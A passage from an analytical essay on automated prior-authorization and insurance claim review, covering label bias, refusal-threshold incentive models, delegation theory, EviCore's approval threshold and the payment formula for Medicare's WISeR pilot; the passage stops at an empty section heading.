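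Wang and colleagues exclude from their critique systems that apply an existing rule, such as software that checks whether someone qualifies for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Much of the work in prior authorization is similar, since the question is whether a request meets the coverage rules now. Their definition also excludes software that learns from reviewers' past decisions, but such software inherits the reviewers' mistakes, except for their inconsistency. A system that refused treatment because it predicted little benefit would clearly fall within their critique.

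Wang and colleagues' conclusion is also less secure than their examples. They report evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases, but for some tools, including one for life insurance, the evidence is only partial or comes from similar products. They blame the companies' secrecy for this, and may be right. The eight tools are also not a random sample, so they cannot show how common the faults are. In their 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but in the abstract they published in 2024 they used the phrase "fail on its own terms" instead.

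Gentler proposals accept that some predictive tools are justified. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences, roughly whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. They turn it into questions about the task and the data for developers to answer when deciding whether to build a tool at all. The four critics later joined a large group of researchers in writing *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which treats an automated system as both a predictor and an intervention whose effects need study.

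### From the test to real use

A system can predict the right thing accurately in a test and do worse in use, most simply because the people it is used on differ from those in the test. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, was built on 1.5 million cases from 300 places. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. A hospital model for predicting sepsis likewise scored well below its maker's figures when outside researchers tested it.

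Developers also tend to have outcome data only for approved cases. Upstart, an online lender, knows which of its borrowers defaulted, but not which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Similarly, an insurer does not know how the treatments it refused to fund would have turned out. If it wrongly believes that a treatment does not help patients with a rare condition, its refusals will prevent it from collecting the evidence that would correct the belief.

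People change as well. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems because predictions become less accurate, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. People also change in response to the system itself. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who fill their CVs with keywords from the advertisement. A clinic with a large billing department could learn which phrases get a request approved, and its patients would then get approval more often than equally ill patients of a doctor who works alone.

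Defenders can reply that people have all these faults too. A reviewer who trained in one hospital may misjudge patients from another, and nobody can retrain her overnight or test her on last year's files to see whether her standards have slipped, but software can be checked this way. However, a program will probably repeat its mistake for every patient in the same position. If ten reviewers each have a different blind spot, a patient who applies again may reach someone who sees the problem.

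So a deployer has to keep showing that the third premise holds, with fresh tests on its own cases. Wang and colleagues say that deployers and developers should have to show that their tools are not harmful, so that critics don't have to prove harm each time. One can accept this without thinking prediction is illegitimate by default, because the deployer holds the records.

### What the decision-maker owes

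An accurate decision can still wrong someone. The fourth premise covers three different complaints: that no person made the decision, that nobody gave proper reasons for it, and that the decider had no right to make it.

People who object that no person made a decision often assume that each case is unique. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of similar delinquents do. The medical statistician Bradford Hill pointed out that if every patient were unique, doctors would have no basis for treatment either, since they also rely on what happened to earlier patients. Human decisions also depend on comparisons with past cases, and making those comparisons in one's head doesn't make the decisions more individual.

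A better reason for wanting a person is that people can respond to what the rule-makers did not foresee. A judge may notice that a defendant cares for a disabled parent, and a reviewer may telephone the clinic about a missing page. But a reviewer with three minutes and no authority to make exceptions cannot respond in this way, while software can request the missing page automatically. The patient can reasonably ask that somebody with the power to change the outcome consider facts the system missed, and that some person answer for the decision, since no one can hold a program responsible. Neither requires a human to make every initial decision.

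Reasons matter because they let people find mistakes, contest them and do better next time. Wang and colleagues think that people subject to a decision need to see the data about them, learn enough about the model to understand the result, and have an accessible way to correct it. They found that none of their eight cases provided this satisfactorily, and they say that providing it would use up much of the money that automation saves. Their worst example is a Dutch welfare system that led the authorities to wrongly accuse about 30,000 parents of fraud. According to Wang and colleagues, many of the decisions were based on incorrect data that the parents could not correct, and the government eventually resigned.

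Human deciders often do no better. The Bureau of Justice Assistance observes that a defendant's demeanour may sway a judge, which makes it unclear how the judge decided and whether the next defendant will get the same treatment. Meehl defined clinical judgement as whatever informal process goes on in an expert's head. A judge can always state a reason afterwards, but it may not be what moved her. (A language model can also write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the system reached its result, so a well-written refusal letter proves nothing either way.)

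A longer written record does not necessarily make a decision easier to question. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes a US revision of the limit on fine-particle air pollution that took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page explanation in place of what the law calls a "concise general statement". He argues that AI could help courts and the public question such records and find the assumptions a decision depends on. US federal agencies already report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on the purpose, tests and versions of each system they use in a decision, and to go through a formal process when an update in effect amends the rule the system applies. These proposals depend on agencies opening their systems to inspection. Courts would have little to question if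 a private vendor treated its system's factors and weights as trade secrets.

*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) adds that advice is legitimate only if its justification convinces the people the adviser is dealing with and the adviser actively looks for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. A vendor could meet the first condition by convincing the agency that pays it, but to meet the second it would have to seek out patients and doctors who think its refusals are wrong.

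The last complaint is that accuracy doesn't give a system the authority to decide, just as a stranger who marked exam papers more accurately than the examiners would still have no right to award degrees. Wang and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar, who argues that many machine learning systems exercise power over people, that this power must be legitimate, and that legitimacy requires public explanations. They add that an agency that buys a system often hands policy choices to the developer without noticing. One such choice is how many valid claims to refuse in order to catch invalid ones.

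They think the demand for justification is greatest where consequences are severe and people have little choice, as in Medicare's pilot. But the complaint about authority would be just as strong if the vendor employed only human reviewers, because it is about giving public power to a contractor.

### The same incentives on both sides

Statistical rules combine information well whoever pays for them, so a conflict of interest does not undermine the general finding behind the first premise. It does weaken the claim that a particular system makes fewer errors, if the evidence comes from a company that gains from refusals and chose which errors to count.

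The conflict of interest weakens the second premise more, because someone has to choose what the system predicts. Wang and colleagues give the example of police who want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads. An insurer could likewise build a system that predicts, perhaps extremely accurately, which refusals patients will accept without an appeal. The third and fourth premises also weaken because, as in the earlier comparison of two insurers with the same model, a company that profits from refusals has less reason to look for wrongful ones and loses more by correcting them. Patients can claim as much as before, but the conflict makes them less likely to get it.

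All these pressures act on people too. A reviewer whose bonus depends on savings may read a borderline file less generously. Anyone who compares profit-driven software with a disinterested doctor would therefore mistake an effect of the payment for an effect of the software. The following invented figures, given as wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims, separate the two effects.

| How the reviewing company is paid | Human reviewers | Automated system |
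|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | 40 | 25 |
| Share of savings | 60 | 50 |

Each row shows what automation changes, and each column shows what the payment changes. The right comparison for judging whether to automate is between the software and people who work under the same incentives. Under either kind of payment, the software refuses fewer valid claims than people do. A critic who compared the 50 with the 40 would wrongly conclude that the software does harm, and a vendor that compared the 25 with the 60 would exaggerate its benefit, because both comparisons mix the effect of automation with the effect of the payment.

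The lower row also needs its own evidence. Reviewers working under a share of savings may resist the pressure to different degrees, whereas a company can raise a system's refusal threshold for every claim at once. If that raised the 50 to 75, automation would help under a fixed fee but do harm under a share of savings, and no test under a fixed fee would detect that harm.

This baseline does not excuse paying a share of savings either. A payer that could offer a fixed fee should also compare the rows of the table, where even human reviewers on a fixed fee refuse fewer valid claims than the system on a share of savings. Sometimes the alternative is no reviewer at all. Before the pilot, a doctor who earned a fee for treating Badalamente made the decision.

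## How a financial interest changes what a system decides

A company that profits from refusing claims can refuse more of them without falsifying any results. Its staff decide what the software predicts and which past cases it learns from. They also decide what threshold a claim must meet to be approved, which cases a person reviews, what happens when a page is missing, and how much work an appeal takes. Each decision usually has several defensible options, and some earn the company more than others.

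### What the system predicts

Wang and colleagues criticise software that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large US hospital, along with the patients' later costs and health records. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme that offered extra nurses and appointments. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

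The software predicted costs well. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, but the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, probably because they had more trouble getting care and because doctors treated them differently. When the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, the Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

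The researchers then trained three models in the same way on the same data and changed only the label, the outcome a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models performed similarly by ordinary measures, so a developer could have defended any of the three. For example, the patients the total-cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, against 12.1% for those the chronic-conditions model ranked highest.

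This does not prove that anyone chose the cost label for profit. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money, and they note that non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost data are widely available and need no cleaning. The manufacturer confirmed the result on its own data for 3.7 million patients, and a new label that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. The case is still a warning about financial interests, because a conventional label that is easy to obtain can do great harm without anyone intending it, and a company that profits from the label can let the harm continue simply by not looking for a better one.

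Standard quality checks may not expose the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have passed the cost label, because cost is well measured and predicts the use of care. Comparing labels directly works better and need not require many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that identified the least biased label using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available. However, an auditor can make this comparison only if someone has recorded the alternative labels.

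An organisation's financial interest can distort the records used to train a system, even if what the system is meant to predict sounds right. Suppose an insurer trains software to predict whether a claim is valid, and counts a past refusal as correct unless an appeal reversed it. If 200 past refusals were wrong and appeals reversed 20 of them, the records list the other 180 valid claims as invalid. The software learns to refuse similar claims, and it scores well for doing so because it is tested against the same records. If the insurer makes appeals difficult, fewer wrong refusals are reversed and the software appears more accurate.

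### From the score to the refusal

A 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a US newsroom, and Capitol Forum shows how a company can change what happens to a request after software has scored it. EviCore, which belongs to the insurer Cigna, reviews requests on behalf of insurers that together cover about 100 million people. Its software scores each request by its chance of approval, approves those above a cut-off and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. The software cannot refuse a request itself. Five former employees said that the company could move the cut-off, which some insiders called "the dial". If the cut-off is 75%, the software immediately approves a request that scores 80%. Raising it to 95% sends the same request to a reviewer, and a company doctor may refuse it.

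In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 100 score below 75% and another 300 score between 75% and 95%. Reviewers refuse 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Raising the review threshold from 75% to 95% therefore increases refusals from 40 to 70, although no reviewer has become stricter. Some of the 30 extra refusals may be right. But nobody reviews a refusal again unless the patient or doctor asks, so raising the threshold can catch more wrongful approvals but no wrongful refusals.

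EviCore's contracts can reward such a change. Some insurers pay it a flat rate, but under other contracts it takes on the cost of a type of care, such as $10 million of scans a year, and keeps some or all of what it does not spend. Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up approvals, and that the teams who develop them and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers to prevent conflicts of interest. That separation may protect a reviewer's judgement of a file, but the conflict can still affect which files reach the reviewer. Most of the evidence about the dial comes from former employees who spoke anonymously, so it is uncertain how often or how far EviCore turned it.

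A company must also choose whether to refuse an incomplete request, approve it, or ask for the missing information. In 2022 Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, paid $13 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that it had set its fax machines to accept only five to ten pages and then refused longer requests for lack of documents. Carelon denied this and admitted no fault. EviCore told ProPublica that missing information is the most common reason for its refusals. That may be true, but a company that profits from refusals has little reason to make documents easier to send, or to update its guidelines quickly when new evidence favours a treatment. A 2018 Medicare audit found that EviCore had contributed to inappropriate refusals for 30 patients because its cancer guidelines were out of date.

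Which refusals last depends partly on how much effort an appeal takes. John Cupp, a 61-year-old maintenance worker in Ohio, had swollen feet and shortness of breath, and his doctor thought he needed a catheter examination of his heart. EviCore refused it twice. The doctor gave up and ordered a stress test, which costs about $315 instead of $3,500, and EviCore approved it. Cupp died of a cardiac arrest the day after the test. Three of the four heart specialists ProPublica consulted thought the catheter examination was appropriate, but the fourth would have chosen the stress test, so it isn't certain that the refusals were wrong.

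Doctors may also stop submitting requests. In Vermont's Medicaid programme, requests for heart scans fell by 38% in little more than a year while EviCore reviewed them. EviCore says that doctors order fewer inappropriate tests once they know that someone is checking. Doctors say that they abandon legitimate requests because fighting the company takes too much work. Both could be true, and counts of refusals and appeals cannot show how much each contributed, because they leave out requests that doctors never made.

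### A model of the refusal threshold

A small model shows how strongly these incentives can act on the refusal threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is valid, *H* the harm of refusing a valid claim, and *K* the cost of paying an invalid one. A neutral decider counts both errors. Refusing has an expected cost of *pH* and paying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*, so the neutral decider refuses when

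*p* < *K*/(*H* + *K*)

Paying a valid claim doesn't count as a loss, because the payer has promised to pay it. If *K* is 1,000 and *H* is 4,000, the threshold is 0.2, so the neutral decider pays any claim with at least a one in five chance of being valid.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a lender that earns a return on each good loan and loses money on each bad one. Its best threshold has the same form, with the lost return in place of *H*. But the lender itself bears both the lost return and the loss on bad loans, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim leaves most of the harm with the patient.

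Now take a payer that ignores *H*. Paying any claim costs it *K*, valid or not. Refusing an invalid claim costs it nothing. If it refuses a valid one, there is a probability *r* that someone reverses the decision, and the payer then owes *K* plus a penalty *F*. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of *pr*(*K* + *F*), and the payer refuses when

*p* < *K*/(*r*(*K* + *F*))

With no penalty, the right-hand side is 1/*r*, which is at least 1, so the payer does best to refuse everything it is unsure of. To match the neutral threshold, *F* must equal (*H* + *K*)/*r* − *K*.

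| Probability that a wrongful refusal is reversed (*r*) | Penalty below which refusing everything pays best | Penalty that gives the neutral threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 49,000 |
| 0.25 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 4,000 |

A penalty of 9,000 thus fully corrects the payer's decisions if half of all wrongful refusals are reversed, but achieves nothing if only a tenth are. A penalty equal to the harm is enough only if every wrongful refusal is discovered. For comparison, ProPublica reports that Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 in 2024 for more than 77 violations, or about $200 each, though some of these may not have been wrongful refusals.

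The probability *r* is easy to confuse with the reversal rate, which counts only the refusals that people appeal. If one in eight wrongly refused patients appeals and 80% of those appeals succeed, their reversal rate is 80% but *r* is only 0.1, because *r* also counts the patients who don't appeal. The share of patients who appeal has to be measured, and it differs between programmes.

The probability *r* also differs between patients. Suppose the penalty is 9,000 and the payer can tell that one patient has a persistent doctor (*r* = 0.5) while another has nobody to help her (*r* = 0.1). The payer will judge the first patient's claims by the neutral threshold and refuse all of the second's. A deployer should therefore not give the system that judges claims any data that predict who will appeal.

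The model assumes that appeals never succeed for invalid claims. If they succeed for a share *s* of those claims, at the same penalty, the payer's threshold becomes (*K*/(*K* + *F*) − *s*)/(*r* − *s*). With *r* at 0.5 and *F* at 9,000, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.11 when *s* is 0.05, and to zero when *s* is 0.1, where the payer approves everything. A large penalty is therefore safe only if the people who hear appeals can tell valid claims from invalid ones, because otherwise it leads the payer to approve invalid claims instead of refusing valid ones.

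Few real payers ignore patients entirely, because some of their staff are clinicians and the law imposes duties. A payer that gives the patient's harm half its true weight, with *r* at 0.1 and no penalty, refuses claims that have less than a 48% chance of being valid. This is much better than refusing every claim, but the threshold is still far from 20%.

A vendor that keeps only a share of the savings has less to gain from each refusal. If it keeps a tenth, *K* in its own calculation falls to 100, and the penalties that restore the neutral threshold fall to a tenth as well, to 4,900 and 900 for the two values of *r* above. Merely losing the fee for a reversed refusal, as Medicare's vendors do, corresponds to a penalty of zero and would not be enough by itself. (Medicare also adjusts its vendors' payments for accuracy, which could act as a penalty.)

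### How much to leave to a biased expert

Besides using penalties, an agency can keep the decision and treat the contractor as an adviser, or let the contractor decide within limits. Economists have worked out when each arrangement is better.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants something different. The adviser reports on what he has seen, and the decision-maker then acts. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which broad category the truth falls into.

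Suppose an agency wants to fund exactly the home care each client needs, and needs are spread evenly between 50 and 150 hours a month. The contractor that assesses the clients would like to fund 10 hours fewer for each, because it keeps part of the savings. The agency knows that if it accepted the contractor's figures, the contractor would take 10 hours off each one. The most the contractor can credibly report is whether a client needs more or less than 120 hours. The agency then funds the middle of the range, either 135 hours or 85. For a client who needs exactly 120 hours, the contractor would like to fund 110, which is equally far from 85 and 135, so it gains nothing by misreporting. But a client who needs 60 hours and one who needs 115 both get 85. A regulator should therefore not expect a vendor's detailed scores to be as informative as they look if the vendor knows how they will affect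 its income.

The agency's typical error under this arrangement is about 18 hours (the square root of the average squared error). If it let the contractor decide, every client would get 10 hours too few, which is a smaller error. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows more generally that delegating to a better-informed agent is better than taking its advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the contractor wanted to fund 40 hours fewer, its reports would be worthless, and the agency would do better to give everyone 100 hours, with a typical error of 29 hours, than to delegate. So an agency can more safely delegate hard cases to a contractor with a small stake than easy cases to one with a large stake. When a rule is simple enough for the agency to apply from the file, delegating adds little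 expertise and still introduces the contractor's bias.

Other models make delegation look less attractive. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010), in *Communication Breakdown*, found that a decision-maker who is unsure of the expert's bias can do better by keeping control and asking for advice. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2011), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, reached a similar result for experts who must spend effort to learn. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* suggests that authority affects learning partly because an expert who will make the decision finds out what is best for himself. A vendor with full authority over refusals might, for instance, put more effort into learning which missing documents justify a refusal than into learning which patients benefit from an injection. Agencies that delegate should therefore specify what the vendor must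 measure.

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows, in a model, that delegation strictly helps a principal only if she would have made the same decision as the agent after seeing what the agent saw. An agency could test this by giving reviewers with no stake the complete files for a random sample of a vendor's refusals. It could then delegate only the kinds of case in which the reviewers usually agree with the vendor. In the same model, a better-informed agent can leave the principal worse off, which is a reason not to give vendors more data automatically.

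By limiting an agent's choices, a principal can restrain its bias and still use much of its expertise. The classic source of this idea is Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation*. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) worked out which decisions a principal should permit when it cannot make payments depend on the decision. When the two parties' aims are close enough, the best set of permitted decisions is a single range. In the home-care example, the agency would forbid any award below 60 hours, which reduces the typical error from 10 hours to about 9.3. The gain is small because the contractor's bias is small. A similar rule for medical claims would let a vendor approve any request but refuse only those below a threshold the agency sets.

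An agency rarely knows how strongly each vendor leans towards refusal. In *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, Tanner (2018) found that if large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones for the party delegating a decision, that party should set the same limit for every agent and not try to sort them by bias. A regulator could therefore set one maximum refusal threshold for all vendors without proving that any of them is biased towards refusal.

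Dessein finds that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who expects a veto proposes what the principal will accept, so the decision uses less of his knowledge. An agency that wants control should usually set limits beforehand on what the expert can decide.

Oversight should also examine where interests diverge. Blattner and colleagues tested this with a model that had over 500 inputs, which they trained on the credit records of more than 200,000 borrowers. An unregulated lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A regulator that relied on a general summary of the model could reduce this gap to 0.9 points, and one whose summary focused on the differences between groups could bring it close to zero. Forcing the lender to use a very simple model reduced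 the gap by only 1.0 point and made its predictions considerably worse. For a payer that gains from refusals, a similar inspection would check for wrongful refusals near the threshold and for changes in the threshold, since a description of the model's usual behaviour could miss both.

All these results protect the principal, which is the organisation that hires the reviewer, not the patient. When a public agency wants valid claims paid, making its vendor follow that goal also helps patients. But if a private insurer hires a reviewer to reduce its spending, a reviewer that does exactly what the insurer wants could make patients worse off. Former EviCore employees told ProPublica that some insurers asked for plans that sent more requests to review. In such cases, a regulator has to set limits for the insurer as well as the reviewer.

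### Whether competition corrects the bias

Defenders of private payers can object that the model leaves out reputation. An insurer that refuses valid claims will lose customers, so it has its own reason to keep the threshold low, and regulators don't need to set it.

If each wrongful refusal damages the payer's reputation and costs it an average of *D* in lost business, its threshold becomes *K*/(*r*(*K* + *F*) + *D*). With *r* at 0.1 and no penalty, *D* must be 4,900 to bring the threshold down to 0.2. If one wrongly refused patient in twenty leaves, each departure must cost the insurer 98,000 in lost profit. That seems implausible for a healthy customer, and an insurer may gain when a patient who needs expensive treatment leaves. The objection holds only if other customers hear about the refusal and leave too.

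Large buyers sometimes react to high refusal rates. Former EviCore employees said that insurers asked the company to refuse less often after doctors or employers' health plans complained, and that EviCore then adjusted its software to approve more. An employer can see how the plan treats thousands of workers, compare that with the previous year, and take a large contract elsewhere, while a patient sees one refusal and usually cannot tell whether it was an error. Competition can therefore restrain the overall refusal rate without making individual refusals more accurate, and it may do little for patients with rare conditions, whose cases hardly affect the total.

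Expert users can miss even a deliberate bias. In *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, Li and Zhou (2025) studied Practice Fusion, a company that sold medical record software to doctors. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the software contained an alert that the company had designed with the drug maker Purdue Pharma to increase sales of Purdue's long-acting opioids. Doctors used the software every day but took the alert for neutral medical advice. The product had once ranked first for customer satisfaction among primary care providers. While the alert was active, its users made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims a year than comparable doctors who used other software. In the years after the alert was removed, the difference was 11.6%, which Li and Zhou attribute largely to habits the doctors had formed.

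The Practice Fusion case undermines the assumption that professionals will notice a biased system because they use it often. It does not show how patients respond to an insurer with a known interest in refusing claims, because the doctors were not insurance customers and the company hid the alert's purpose. State limits on opioid prescribing did little to reduce the alert's lasting effect, but the effect was significantly smaller in states where the public paid more attention to the company's 2020 legal settlement. Users apparently changed their behaviour once they learned of the bias, which investigators had to uncover first.

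Even a customer who notices an error may not be able to make the deployer pay for it. Many working Americans get their health insurance through an employer and change insurers when they change jobs, and most join Medicare at 65. If an insurer refuses a treatment that would have prevented an operation ten years later, another insurer or Medicare may well pay for the operation. A lender that keeps its loans, by contrast, loses money on its own bad approvals within a few years.

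Competition therefore works best when buyers see results across many cases, can switch, and buy from a company that bears the later cost of its mistakes. Patients in Medicare's pilot cannot choose another vendor. They can leave the pilot by moving to a private Medicare Advantage plan, but those plans routinely require prior authorization too. To help people choose between private insurers, a regulator could have independent reviewers check a random sample of each insurer's refusals and publish how many they found to be wrong. Customers could not tell from the refusal rate alone whether an insurer was careful or merely strict.

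## Contractors paid for refusals: the evidence from Medicare

There is more evidence about the vendors in the Medicare pilot that delayed Richard Badalamente's injection than about most reviewers with a financial interest in refusing claims. CMS has published the formula that sets the vendors' pay, a lawsuit has brought out internal records from the first months, and researchers have compared treatment in the pilot states with treatment elsewhere. The incentive is easy to calculate, but its effect on patients is much harder to isolate, partly because the pilot began badly for reasons that had little to do with how the vendors are paid.

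### The pilot and the case for it

The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began on January 1, 2026, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. One company reviews requests in each state: Virtix Health in Washington, Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Zyter in Arizona and Humata Health in Oklahoma. The reviews cover more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some of the states, skin substitutes. CMS left out emergency care and treatments given only to hospital inpatients. It chose treatments that already had published coverage rules, and the companies are supposed to apply those rules without making new ones.

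CMS gave its reasons for the pilot in the *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), which invited companies to take part. It cites an estimate that waste makes up about 25% of all US health spending. That figure covers the whole health system, so it provides little information about any one treatment. MedPAC's estimate for low-value services in traditional Medicare is much smaller, between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion in 2022. CMS also stresses harm to patients, citing a study that linked as many as 6,700 premature deaths to treatment by providers who were later prosecuted for fraud or abuse.

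Doctors' own incentives are central to the argument. The Federal Register's *Medicare Program Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the official notice of the pilot, warns that paying for each service may encourage waste. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* accepts that most providers put patients before profit, but says that some supply expensive items such as skin substitutes to patients who may not benefit. KFF found that skin substitutes, CMS's most striking example, account for the vast majority of both spending and spending growth among the pilot's treatments. But that growth came mainly from higher prices, which refusals do not lower. CMS dealt with prices separately by standardising its payment rates across the country.

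Medicare already used regional contractors, which are private insurers, to process claims and check some medical records before paying, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings. It also had an older prior authorization programme for a short list of services. CMS reports that half-yearly spending on five kinds of outpatient procedure, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, fell from $51 million to $35 million between late 2019 and late 2023, and that prior authorization contributed to the fall. An evaluation of a similar scheme for scheduled ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

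These results support advance review but not a contingency fee. Hanson notes that Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. CMS says it wants to test the share of savings as a new payment approach, but the pilot is badly designed to do so. It introduced advance review, new technology and the contingency fee together, and every vendor gets the same percentage. A comparison with other states can therefore measure only their combined effect. CMS could have measured the effect of the fee by paying three of the six vendors a fixed amount per request.

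### What one refusal is worth

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) gives the payment for a refused request as the product of four terms:

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The *regional benchmark* is an estimate of what Medicare would have spent. CMS takes the claims it paid for that treatment in the state over the previous 12 months, adjusts them to current prices and averages the cost of the whole visit, excluding the patient's share. The *discount* removes savings that Medicare would probably have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for the treatment in that state that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The *payment rate* is 25% for every treatment in every state. The *quality multiplier* is 100% for vendors that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for those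 that earn fewer.

Suppose the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 3%, the figure that CMS used as an example when it invited applications.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | $1,000.00 |
| After the 3% discount | $970.00 |
| After the 25% payment rate, for a vendor with a high quality score | $242.50 |
| The same refusal with a middling quality score | $230.38 |
| The same refusal with the lowest quality score | $218.25 |

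The multiplier applies to the payment itself, so a vendor with the worst quality score loses 10% of its payment, not 10 percentage points, and still receives 22.5% of the discounted benchmark. Published accounts of the payment rate differ. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that vendors could receive "as much as 20 percent" of the savings, while CMS's guide to the vendors' amended agreements gives 25%. CMS had amended the agreements by late December 2025, which may explain the difference.

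If a doctor provides the treatment without asking first, the vendor reviews the bill instead. The doctor has 45 days to send the medical records. If the vendor refuses the bill, it earns the same percentage of the actual amount that Medicare would have paid, less the same discount.

The formula counts the full benchmark as saved, even if Medicare pays for another treatment instead. If a patient who is refused a $1,000 injection has $600 of other care, Medicare saves only $400. It still owes the vendor $242.50, which leaves it with $157.50. If the other care costs more than $757.50, Medicare loses money on the refusal. CMS says it may monitor whether refused patients go on to have more surgery or take more pain medication, but the formula does not deduct the cost of this care from the vendor's payment.

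The vendor also earns nothing when a doctor decides not to make a request. If advance review works mainly by discouraging doctors from proposing useless treatment, a contingency fee pays the vendor for only part of what the review achieves, and only in cases where a doctor thought the treatment was worth requesting.

### Whether the safeguards offset the fee

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the terms discourage wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The vendor pays for all these reviews but gets only one payment per patient and treatment, and none if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS also audits the vendors' decisions. It can reduce a vendor's pay for inaccuracy or delay, withhold it, or remove the vendor from the pilot.

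The cost of repeated reviews does give vendors a reason to approve valid requests the first time. How strong a reason depends on how many doctors and patients give up. Suppose that software can approve a valid request at no cost, that each review by a clinician costs the vendor $50, and that every doctor who resubmits succeeds after one more review. Refusing a valid request then costs the vendor $50 straight away and another $50 if the doctor resubmits, but earns it $242.50 if nobody does. If *g* is the share who give up, the vendor's average gain is

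242.50*g* − 50 − 50(1 − *g*)

which is positive when *g* is above about 34%. For an implanted device with a benchmark of $20,000 and the same discount, the fee is $4,850, and refusing valid requests pays as soon as about 2% of doctors and patients give up. These costs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. A review costs much the same whatever the treatment, while the fee rises with the price, so the safeguard is weakest where a refusal saves most.

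A doctor cannot appeal against the refusal of a request. The doctor must first provide the treatment and bill Medicare, which automatically refuses to pay, and then appeal against that second refusal. If the appeal succeeds, CMS takes back the vendor's fee. But if the doctor is unwilling to risk working unpaid and the patient goes without treatment, there is no refused bill to appeal against, and the vendor keeps its fee even if the refusal was wrong.

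The reduction for poor quality is also small compared with what a vendor can earn by refusing more. A vendor with 10,000 payable refusals at $242.50 each earns $2,425,000. Suppose it refuses another 2,000 requests that are valid, nobody overturns these refusals, and an audit puts its score in the lowest band. It then earns $218.25 on each of 12,000 refusals, or $2,619,000, which is $194,000 more. Any increase in payable refusals above about 11% more than offsets the lowest multiplier. Because payment depends on the band, a vendor also loses nothing when its score falls from 100% to 85%, or when it falls further within the lowest band.

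CMS's power to withhold payment or remove a vendor is a stronger deterrent, since a removed company would lose years of fees. Its effect depends on how well auditors find wrongful refusals that no doctor has challenged.

Vendors could also be paid for refusing requests over paperwork. A vendor earns nothing when it dismisses a request that lacks a valid Medicare number or was sent to the wrong company. But it can refuse a request that does not contain enough documentation, and the guide's conditions for payment do not rule out a fee for such a refusal. The vendor could therefore earn $242.50 if a doctor never sends a missing page, even when the patient plainly needs the treatment.

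In July 2026, CMS began exempting doctors from the approval requirement if they had made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved. Vendors may set an easier standard but not a stricter one. The vendor's own decisions determine who reaches 90%, so a strict vendor will exempt few doctors. A vendor cannot earn fees from exempt doctors, but it also saves the cost of reviewing their requests.

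### Refusals and delays in the first three months

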